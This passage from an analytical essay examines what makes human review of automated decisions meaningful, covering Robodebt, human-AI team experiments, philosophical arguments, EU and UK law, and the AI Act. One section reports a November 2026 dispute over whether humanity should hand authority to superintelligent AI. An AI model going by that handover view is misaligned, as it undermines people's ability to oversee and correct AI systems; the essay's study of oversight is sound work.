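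That method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would assume they earned A$500 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The government then asked people to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes years after they had thrown away their payslips. According to a Federal Court judge, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million.

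The decision chain had no obvious owner. The Department of Human Services proposed and ran the scheme, another department was in charge of welfare policy, ministers approved it, and private debt collectors pursued the money. Few people examined any particular debt. But this was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the calculation was simple division, and anyone who had worked irregular shifts could have explained what was wrong with it.

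The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard more than 100 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that using averages in this way was inconsistent with the law, and that the proposal put to the Cabinet in 2015 left this out. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to the Cabinet, had allowed it to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal problem had disappeared. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also considered that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, had failed to act when she had the chance to get legal advice.

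The warnings continued once the scheme was running, and in 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to Campbell about what she was seeing. From that year, appeals tribunal members set aside individual debts because averages couldn't prove them. The government didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have been harder to limit to one person's case. In 2018 an outside law firm gave officials a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, and the officials left it as a draft. As with NaviHealth's appeals, people could win their own cases while the rule that had harmed them stayed in place.

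So Robodebt did have owners, at least in the sense that identifiable people could have stopped it and were in a position to understand it, but for years nobody held them to account. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Most of the commission's evidence concerned memos, meetings and legal advice, which organisations that use neural networks also produce. Even so, a learning system might leave investigators with less to find than Robodebt's simple software did.

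The search was also slow and expensive. It took a change of government and a royal commission that could compel people to testify, years after the first letters went out. People who received a debt notice had 28 days to respond, so finding the owner that late was of little use to them.

### Naming an owner in advance

An organisation can avoid such a search by naming the owner before the system acts. A city might record which official can stop each demolition, and who set the programme's threshold and can suspend the programme. The family could then ask a person for an explanation instead of writing to a department. The named person would also know beforehand that they might be questioned, which may be the stronger reason for naming them.

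The danger is that the city names somebody who never had any control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Operators misread the state of the reactor partly because a panel light showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, not whether it had closed. The valve was stuck open, but much of the early blame fell on the operators.

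People may accept this role without being pushed into it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten critical situations and had up to seven seconds to respond to each. A support system let them choose from all six possible actions, or from only four, two or one. In the last situation, every available action led to a crash. Afterwards, participants with only one option felt less responsible than the others. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, although none of them could have saved the drone.

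The experiment measured how responsible people felt in a task with no real consequences. Their actual responsibility for that final crash seems to have been minimal. The researchers see a benefit in the result, because designers may be able to remove dangerous options without making operators feel detached. They also recognise the risk that designers will offer a pseudo-choice instead. An operator given two buttons could sincerely accept the blame for something that neither button would have prevented.

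The group with one option also made the best decisions in the earlier situations, when the system's remaining action was the right one. A company that cared only about crashes would therefore have a reason to remove the choice, but it could then honestly call the person only a monitor or an assistant, not the owner of the decision. Participants in every group held the AI and its developer about equally responsible. The researchers find this worrying because most philosophers deny that software can be a moral agent, and an operator who believes it can be one might assume that the system has already considered the ethics.

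A city can check whether it has named a real owner before anything goes wrong. It could have the official refuse a planted file and see whether the refusal stops the crew or the software just sends the file to somebody else. It could also ask the official what evidence the score leaves out, and whether anyone has ever been marked down for refusing too often. If the official can't answer, the city should look further up the chain. At NaviHealth, naming the case managers as the owners of the denials would have put Lynch's name on decisions she couldn't make, but whoever set the 1% target could have explained it and changed it.

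## The argument that accuracy should decide

An official with a real power to refuse can stop a wrongful demolition, but can also overrule a machine that was right. If the machine is right more often than the official, giving the official the last word may do more harm than good. The argument goes:

1. A person facing a grave decision has a claim to the best decision available.
2. On many tasks, a machine now makes better decisions than a person.
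3. A human reviewer often makes the machine's decisions worse.
4. So a rule that requires a human judgment can harm the people it is supposed to protect.

Suppose software chooses the right treatment for 99% of a hospital's patients and surgeons working alone do so for 95%. When surgeons review the software's choices, 97% of patients get the right treatment. Out of 10,000 patients, 100 would get the wrong treatment from the software alone and 300 with review. A hospital that insists on review has to justify those 200 extra mistakes, some of which may be fatal.

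A good reply to this argument has to work even if the software is excellent. Pointing out that accuracy counts all errors equally doesn't help, because a defender can define the best decision as the one with the smallest expected loss. Saying that the software might be wrong doesn't help either, since the surgeons are wrong more often.

### When people and AI decide together

Considerable evidence supports the claim about reviewers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people and AI did alone and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

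The combinations did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians consider small. It was larger, at 0.54, when the AI was better than the people. When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. One study in the analysis found both patterns using the same interface and equally accurate AI:

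| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers are least useful where the AI most outperforms them.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and there was some reason to think the problem might go away. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022–23. But newer evidence shows much the same pattern as the old. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people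 alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked just 30 at each stage. Still, almost none of these studies were in the earlier analysis, so the agreement between the two is fairly convincing.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people who saw the predictions of a 90% accurate lie-detection model were right only 76% of the time, even though they had been told the model's accuracy and confidence. Since the question was yes-or-no, they must have rejected at least 15% of the model's correct answers.

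More accurate AI may make good human review harder to get. Supervisors tend to miss rare errors, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon that says the cost of keeping them vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate.

### Where people still helped

The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance, too few to show much. In the 2026 update, combinations of people and AI did better when each did different parts of the work, though the comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the better results. Combinations also did better at creating content than at choosing between fixed options.

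Feedback may matter too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its output. The evidence is tentative, because no study compared giving feedback with withholding it. Officials can't easily learn this way from real demolitions, because they may discover a mistake only after a home is destroyed, but they could practise on old files with known answers.

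Another option is to give people only the cases that are difficult for the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Its help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right and didn't measurably lower their accuracy on the ones it got wrong.

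*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people checking requests for a court ruling against a defendant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an AI assistant than without one. Encouraging results like this don't bear on the argument, because reviewers can do better with an assistant and still be no more accurate than the assistant alone.

The experiments also differ from the demolition case in the consequences of a mistaken override. When a reviewer can only stop an irreversible act, a mistaken override usually causes a delay. If each building has a 99.5% probability of being empty, an official would have to be more than 199 times as likely to refuse an occupied building as an empty one to improve accuracy. Using the council's figures of 100 for clearing a ruin and 10,000 for destroying a home, being twice as likely is enough to reduce the city's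 losses, leaving aside the official's salary.

So a reviewer who lowers a system's accuracy can still be well worth having. But this defence gets weaker as the machine improves. If only one building in 10,000 is occupied, the official has to be about 100 times as likely to refuse an occupied building as an empty one for the review to be worthwhile. The defence may fail entirely in the hospital, where a delay can kill.

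### A right to a better decision

Some legal scholars argue that people should get the best available decision. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls their reasoning the "Better Decision Argument" and identifies Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese as its main proponents. On this view, the usual reasons for wanting a human decision, such as fairness and dignity, are really reasons for wanting a decision with certain qualities. If software is biased, its developers should fix it, and people are biased too. An official can treat a claimant as a number as easily as a program can. A fast answer may even show a claimant more respect than a slow one.

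On this view, people are already involved because they choose the data, the goal and the rules. The only question is whether a person must also decide a particular case after the machine has processed it. Huq doubts that there is a general right to such a human decision, although he makes an exception for morally charged decisions. Cox thinks that exception is harder to defend now that language models can produce passable moral reasoning.

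Cox rejects the common answer that only people can explain their decisions, using an imaginary judge who must rule on whether a defendant who injured one person to save others has to pay damages. The judge is evenly torn between two legal theories. Under each theory, the answer is obvious and a mistake would be serious, but the two answers are opposite. It would be rational for the judge to toss a coin but not to admit this in the written opinion, because the case is not a toss-up under either theory. The judge's published reasons will therefore differ from what settled the case, even though the judge is honest and conscientious by ordinary standards.

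But Cox also thinks the Better Decision Argument fails, because it assumes that people know what "better" means. Someone can have all the facts and still be unsure what they ought to do, which is called normative uncertainty. A person deciding alone can face it, so it isn't the same as disagreement. It would remain even if engineers could make a machine follow any instruction perfectly.

Cox argues that it is irrational to build only the most plausible theory into the machine when much more is at stake under a less plausible one. Suppose the council is 90% confident that a destroyed home should count as a loss of 10,000, and 10% confident that it should count as 1,000,000. For a building with a 0.995 probability of being empty, demolition has an expected value of 49.5 on the first view and −4,900.5 on the second. Weighted by the council's confidence in each, the result is −445.5, so a council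 that took its own doubts into account would not demolish the building, but a machine that used only the likelier figure would.

A machine could do this calculation too, so the example doesn't show that a person must decide. Cox discusses newer designs for machines that treat their goals as uncertain, act cautiously and ask people questions. The calculation also assumes that losses under both views can be measured on the same scale. Moral theories often don't share a scale, and philosophers have no agreed way to compare them. Somebody has to choose a method, but could do so once for the whole city.

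The argument does support leaving some questions open until a case raises them. Cox calls how much to settle at once the "scope of choice". Drivers need general rules because nobody can weigh the ethics of swerving for a squirrel while it is in the road. But courts exist partly to deal with hard cases, and a new case can change people's minds about the rule itself.

Suppose a family of farm workers sleeps in a house only during the harvest. A perfect model would classify the house as empty in February. But whether the city may demolish it depends on whether it is still the family's home, which the council never considered. A more accurate model would not settle that question, because the classification is already correct.

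### Recognition and survival

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, objects to machine decisions even when they match what human experts would decide. She is concerned with decisions by people who have a duty towards the person affected, such as doctors and judges. She argues that someone who receives a life sentence, or learns that an insurer won't pay for a life-saving treatment, deserves to have the decision made by a person who appreciates what it means for their life. She draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's concept of recognition respect, which people deserve simply as persons. In her view, neither software nor an official who only reports its output can give this respect. Someone has to endorse the decision for that particular person and "bear the moral weight".

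A patient might reply that they would rather survive than be recognised. If review by a surgeon raises the chance of a wrong treatment from 1% to 3%, the surgeon's sense of the moral weight is little comfort to a patient who dies from the wrong treatment. Susienka allows for this objection by claiming a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, which she says the public should help to identify. She also accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, even though something is still lost.

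The demands for accuracy and for human judgment conflict less than they seem to. A surgeon can accept the software's choice of treatment because it chooses better, and still ask the patient whether they want the treatment at all. The software's record doesn't settle that question, because it is about the patient's life and not about medicine. A conscious patient can also say how much they value a surgeon's review.

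Susienka weakens her case by saying that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability. A patient who is told she has a 99% chance of surviving an operation has learned something useful, and doctors also rely on their experience with other patients. Susienka's second argument doesn't depend on this claim. People who hand over grave decisions may lose the ability to make them and the habit of asking whether the rules are good. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence in person may start to doubt the law that requires it. This is a reason for people to keep deciding some cases, though it hardly shows that they must decide all of them.

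### From the average to the single case

Before anyone knows which homes the city will destroy, every family has reason to prefer the method that destroys the fewest, provided that all families face the same risk. This is true even though a family that loses its home gains nothing from the low error rate of the city's model.

Susienka describes COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. It wrongly rated Black people as high risk more often than it did white people, and it made the opposite error more often with white people. Its owner, Equivant, rejects many of the criticisms, and the dispute is partly about what counts as fair.

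A model's average accuracy can hide worse results for one group, even when the model is clearly better overall. Suppose officials misjudge 2% of buildings in every part of a city, which is 200 out of 10,000. A model misjudges 0.5% of the 9,000 buildings in most of the city and 8% of the 1,000 in a district where many tenants have no electricity account in their own name. The model makes only 125 mistakes in total, but people in that district are four times as likely to have their building misjudged as they were under the officials.

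An official reading one file at a time probably wouldn't notice if the model did worse in some districts. The city needs someone who counts errors by district and can suspend the model in those districts. If a later version is better in every district, this objection no longer applies.

A single model can also make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 1,000 occupied houses are on the city's list. If many officials judge the houses, each with an independent 1% chance of misjudging a house, the city will destroy about ten homes, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If one model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that affects every house, the expected loss and the accuracy measured over many such cities are the same, but the city will destroy either none of the homes or all 1,000.

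When decisions are reversible, a shared flaw can be an advantage because engineers can correct it once for everyone, but a demolition can't be undone. The city could still limit the damage by demolishing 50 buildings at a time and checking each batch before going on. It could also have officials look at evidence that the model doesn't use, although a second model built in a different way might do this as well.

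An organisation may also make more decisions when they are cheap and accurate. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency makes mistakes half as often as before, but AI helps people send it three times as many applications, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half. Limiting the number of decisions would prevent this, whether people or machines make them.

### The public dispute of November 2026

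The same argument has been made publicly about much larger decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, in that refusing to hand over control looks irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than people.

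Mills also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people will want to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake. Amodei also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said Amodei has often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

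Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against such a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all human agency would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

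Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have always claimed that it makes better decisions. Even if that were true, he wrote, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He thought such automation could save many lives, but he saw reasons to limit it in some areas, including the use of AI to build more powerful AI. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling similar products.

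His post didn't mention the February remark, but the distinction may explain it, since a self-driving car makes life-critical decisions without governing anybody. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to separate the two questions. Demolition shows why, since it involves both a task (deciding whether a building is empty) and an act of government (ordering its destruction).

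Amodei's point about legitimacy holds even if AI makes excellent decisions, but it doesn't settle whether a person must consider every case. An elected council keeps the power to govern if it sets the rules for a demolition model, publishes the model's errors and can switch it off, even if no official reviews individual cases.

### Which replies need a person in every case

One way to sort the replies is to ask which would be met if such a council answered for every mistake but nobody looked at individual buildings. This arrangement would be enough to deal with unequal errors, repeated errors and the number of demolitions, and to satisfy the demand for legitimacy. For these purposes, case-by-case review is one possible tool, and often a poor one, because the problems show up only across many cases.

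Cox's argument requires more than this, but it doesn't require someone to judge every building. Someone has to decide the cases that raise a question the rule didn't settle, like the farm workers' house. These cases are hard to find because the model may be both confident and correct about them. The city could let anyone who receives a notice bring the case to an official with the power to refuse. It would also need to review some cases on its own initiative, because the people with the most at stake may be away for the winter.

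Recognition is the only rationale that supports human judgment in every grave case, and its strength depends on what a refusal does to the person affected. When a hospital wants to treat someone, a surgeon's mistaken refusal harms the patient whom the review was supposed to respect. When a state wants to imprison someone or destroy their home, a refusal spares that person, who has little reason to object to an extra chance of mercy. The refusal may harm others, such as the neighbours of a dangerous ruin or the next victim of a violent offender. But a city that wants to demolish someone's home can't use the patient's argument that survival matters more than recognition.

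## Legal tests for a real human decision

European law already gives people a limited right to a human decision, so courts and regulators have had to work out what counts as one. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation protects people whose personal data an organisation processes, so it might not cover the demolition programme, since the city may hold no data about whoever is sleeping in a supposedly empty house. We will assume here that it does.

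### What "solely" means

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. Under its three exceptions, an organisation may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

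In guidelines revised in 2018, European regulators rejected a literal reading of Article 22 of the GDPR, under which a single click by an official would take a decision outside the article. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes their warning that an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the person carrying it out has to consider all the relevant data. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that this person must also have the authority and competence to change the decision.

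An official who approves the whole queue unread fails the guidelines' test, while the careful official who sends an inspector passes. The test overlaps with the four conditions for a judgment, especially the power to refuse, but it doesn't expressly require the official to know the consequences of a mistake.

If the official's involvement is meaningful, Article 22 does not apply at all, however much the score influenced the decision.

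### The score as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

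In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally couldn't explain the scoring because it doesn't have the information.

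Suppose a company sells the city its vacancy scores, and officials approve nearly every building above the threshold. Under this ruling, the company might not be able to claim that it only supplied a number. That would help in a long decision chain by placing duties on the people who know how the score works. The 16.6-day estimate in Frances Walter's file might have counted as a decision by the same reasoning if EU law had applied.

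But, like an override rate, the share of decisions that follow the score is weak evidence of whether anyone made a judgment. The ruling gives no test for telling a careful official from one who signs without reading. The judges accepted the German court's description of the banks' heavy reliance on scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, so they didn't have to examine how any bank employee used them.

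In February 2025, the court ruled on another credit check case, in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. It ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The ruling affects what an organisation must explain, but doesn't change the test for whether a decision counts as automated.

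### Uber's risk team

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers it accused of fraud. Its software had flagged the drivers, and two employees on a risk team had to agree before Uber closed an account. An Amsterdam court ruled in 2021 that this was enough human involvement because the employees made the final decision, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the drivers. Uber said that its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber hadn't shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and the conversation settled the outcome. Uber's internal rules required employees to look beyond the software's information, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm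 BDK Advokati, but the company didn't explain how they had influenced these decisions.

The court reached a different conclusion about the fourth driver. Uber had interviewed that person before closing the account, and the court found this enough to make human intervention plausible.

An organisation therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did, and a written procedure may not be enough. In the demolition case, the city could show that officials sent inspectors or answered phone calls, and that some demolitions stopped as a result. An interview is useful evidence because it can bring in facts that the software lacks, but it doesn't show that the driver's answers could have changed the decision. An official who phones an occupant and then sends the crew regardless might look better in court than one who only studied the photographs, even for an hour.

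The court ruled on two related cases the same day. In one, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked about its fraud probability scores, earning profiles and allocation of rides. The drivers in all three cases wanted to know how the companies' algorithms worked, and Metikoš reports that the court granted most of their requests. Trade secrets didn't justify withholding everything, and the companies had to disclose the factors they took into account and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision.

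The court limited this right to fully automated decisions, so the Uber driver who got an interview lost the claim for information, while the three who had no interview won theirs. Adding a person to the process can therefore deprive someone of an explanation of the software, even if the software did most of the deciding. *Humanwashing* predicts that most AI systems will fall outside these GDPR rights because they involve a person somewhere. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which granted a request in 2020 although the decision wasn't fully automated.

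The Dutch regulator has since enforced the existing test by fining Uber nearly €825 million over conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber temporarily suspended some drivers suspected of fraud, and the regulator said computers sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber denied ever automating permanent removals and said suspensions were usually brief.

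### Red, amber and green candidates

In 2025, Parliament added the regulators' test to the UK GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the UK regulator's report on recruitment, explains how the regulator applies the wording. A person must be able to really influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate doesn't count as meaningfully involved.

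Most employers told the ICO that their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence often contradicted this. In the ICO's example, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of the red candidates solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one and had access to all their answers.

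The test therefore applies to each decision, and the same reviewer can pass it on some decisions and fail it on others. If the official carefully checks buildings just above the threshold but clicks through those with a score of 0.999 without checking them, only the decisions about the first group have meaningful human involvement.

The ICO also says that designing or configuring a model isn't enough, because this happens long before any decision about a real person. On that view, the councillors who voted to demolish every building above 0.999 were not involved in the decision about a particular house. Even if they judged the rule carefully, the demolition would still count as automated in law.

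British employers can automate decisions openly, without human review of each one, if they provide safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention. This at least removes the incentive to pretend that someone reviewed each case. In its report, the ICO expected employers either to involve a person in the decisions or to automate them openly with safeguards. It was also consulting on new guidance about automated decisions.

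### What a reviewer may consider

The Dutch draft focuses more on what reviewers can consider. Under the draft, reviewers should be able to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, including anything the affected person tells them. If they cannot decide what is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated. For example, an algorithm might treat a misplaced comma as a sign of fraud, or flag a blank address that is being kept secret for the person's protection. A reviewer could recognise either mistake, but could correct it only if the rules allowed them to.

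This would catch a problem that an ordinary check of the official's authority might miss. Suppose an official can refuse a demolition, but only if the records contain an error. Under the Dutch criteria, the decision could still count as automated, because the official can't act on other evidence that somebody lives there.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recognises that this freedom has drawbacks. Contacting people for more information can burden them, and reviewers may be biased or find it hard to defend their view against a precise score. In one of the draft's examples, an interviewer doubts that an applicant can lead, but an algorithm has given the applicant 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The authority also warns that working through a list of questions about human involvement can distract an organisation from whether the decision is ethical at all.

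The 2025 EDPS report, which expressly offers no legal interpretation, defines meaningful oversight as a person's active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. That is a sensible aim for an organisation, but better decisions don't show that anyone made a judgment.

The report makes a more practical recommendation for heavily used systems. If reviewers rely strongly on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and introduce effective oversight. As an example of oversight without power, the report cites England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm to adjust grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower results than their teachers had predicted, and an external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

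### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education and border control. A separate article sets out the duties of organisations that use them.

| Who | What the Act requires | In the demolition case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, which develops the system | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and build in or specify the measures this needs | The vendor displays the age of the meter readings and provides a way to refuse |
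| Deployer, which uses the system | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | The city trains the official and makes sure the contractor respects a refusal |
| Overseer | Be in a position to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system | The official knows that the model mistakes disconnected homes for empty ones, and can halt the demolition |

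The provider and the deployer must put the overseer in a position to make a judgment, but Article 14 generally doesn't require one in each case. A city could have a good interface, a trained official and a working stop button, and the official could still approve everything without reading it. The city must also monitor the system, so ignoring 300 approvals in ten minutes might breach its duties. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require a test of whether officials catch errors.

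The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities if they consider this check disproportionate. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in some significant decisions, even if a person made the final decision. This partly fills the gap that the Uber ruling left.

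Article 14 doesn't yet apply to these systems. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* gives the original date as 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, postponed it. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării* reports that under a political deal reached in May 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment, education and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts. EU lawmakers adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

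The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR to let organisations treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would change when full automation is allowed, not what counts as meaningful human involvement. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that companies could then justify automation simply because their business model depends on it. National governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had yet to adopt its own (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*).

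### Reserving the decision for a profession

California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, doesn't let health insurers' software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software also can't rely only on data about groups of patients.

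This avoids the argument over "solely", because a professional must decide however much or little the software contributes. The rule applies mainly to decisions against the patient. It doesn't prohibit software from approving care, so patients needn't wait for a doctor to confirm an approval. A city could similarly let software remove a building from the demolition list, but allow only a licensed surveyor, who would have a professional reputation and a licence to protect, to order its demolition.

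A licence doesn't ensure that its holder reads the file, as the 1.2-second average for Cigna's doctors suggests. California's duty to consider the individual patient addresses this, but enforcing it would require evidence of what doctors do. It also matters whether the reviewer's profession is relevant to the decision. A surveyor can tell whether a roof is about to collapse but may know little about why a household has used no electricity for six months.

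### Whether irreversibility raises the standard

In these tests, irreversibility mostly affects which decisions are regulated, not how carefully someone must review them. Under the European guidelines, a prolonged or permanent effect is one sign that a decision is significant enough for Article 22. Once the article applies, the test for meaningful involvement is the same for a demolition as for a refused loan. The AI Act lists reversibility among the criteria for adding uses to its high-risk category. It also requires oversight proportionate to the risks, which could justify a stricter review of demolitions, but it doesn't specify one.

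Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal agencies requires a human to make the final decision where mistakes are hardest to undo. It grades decisions by their impact, from effects that are reversible and brief to those that are irreversible and perpetual, and the requirement applies at the two highest levels. The directive doesn't specify how the person must reach the decision.

The value of a right to human intervention also depends on timing. It can work well after an automated loan refusal, because the bank can still lend the money, but a reviewer cannot undo a demolition. For an irreversible act, the city would have to notify people and give them time to reply before it acts. The ICO's requirement that a person can influence a decision before it takes effect helps, but only if somebody uses that influence.

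### Green's case for institutional oversight

All these tests concern the quality of the human step, which a city could improve without asking whether it should use the model at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for meaningful human input. Green argues that most research, including experiments on reviewers, contradicts the policies' assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes.

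Green also argues that an ineffective safeguard can make matters worse by making a flawed system seem acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider scores from COMPAS, the program that estimates reoffending, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the scores can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

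Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who introduce a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green accepts that the investigators should have done better, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to introduce the technology. A system whose purpose is unjust would still be objectionable with perfect reviewers, and having them might make it harder to argue for abandoning it.

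Green therefore proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it, in two stages. It would first publish a report covering three questions:

- whether the use violates fundamental rights, in which case no amount of oversight would make it acceptable;
- how much the decision depends on individual discretion;
- whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for what is at stake.

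If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it would also need evidence that they can. Researchers could first test the arrangement on members of the public, then on the staff who would use it. The second stage is approval by the public or an elected body. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

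The demolition department would then have to test its officials on old files before it bought the model. If they missed most occupied houses with 96 seconds per file, the council would learn this before a crew destroyed a home. It would also have to defend its definition of "empty" in public, which none of the tests for an individual reviewer requires.

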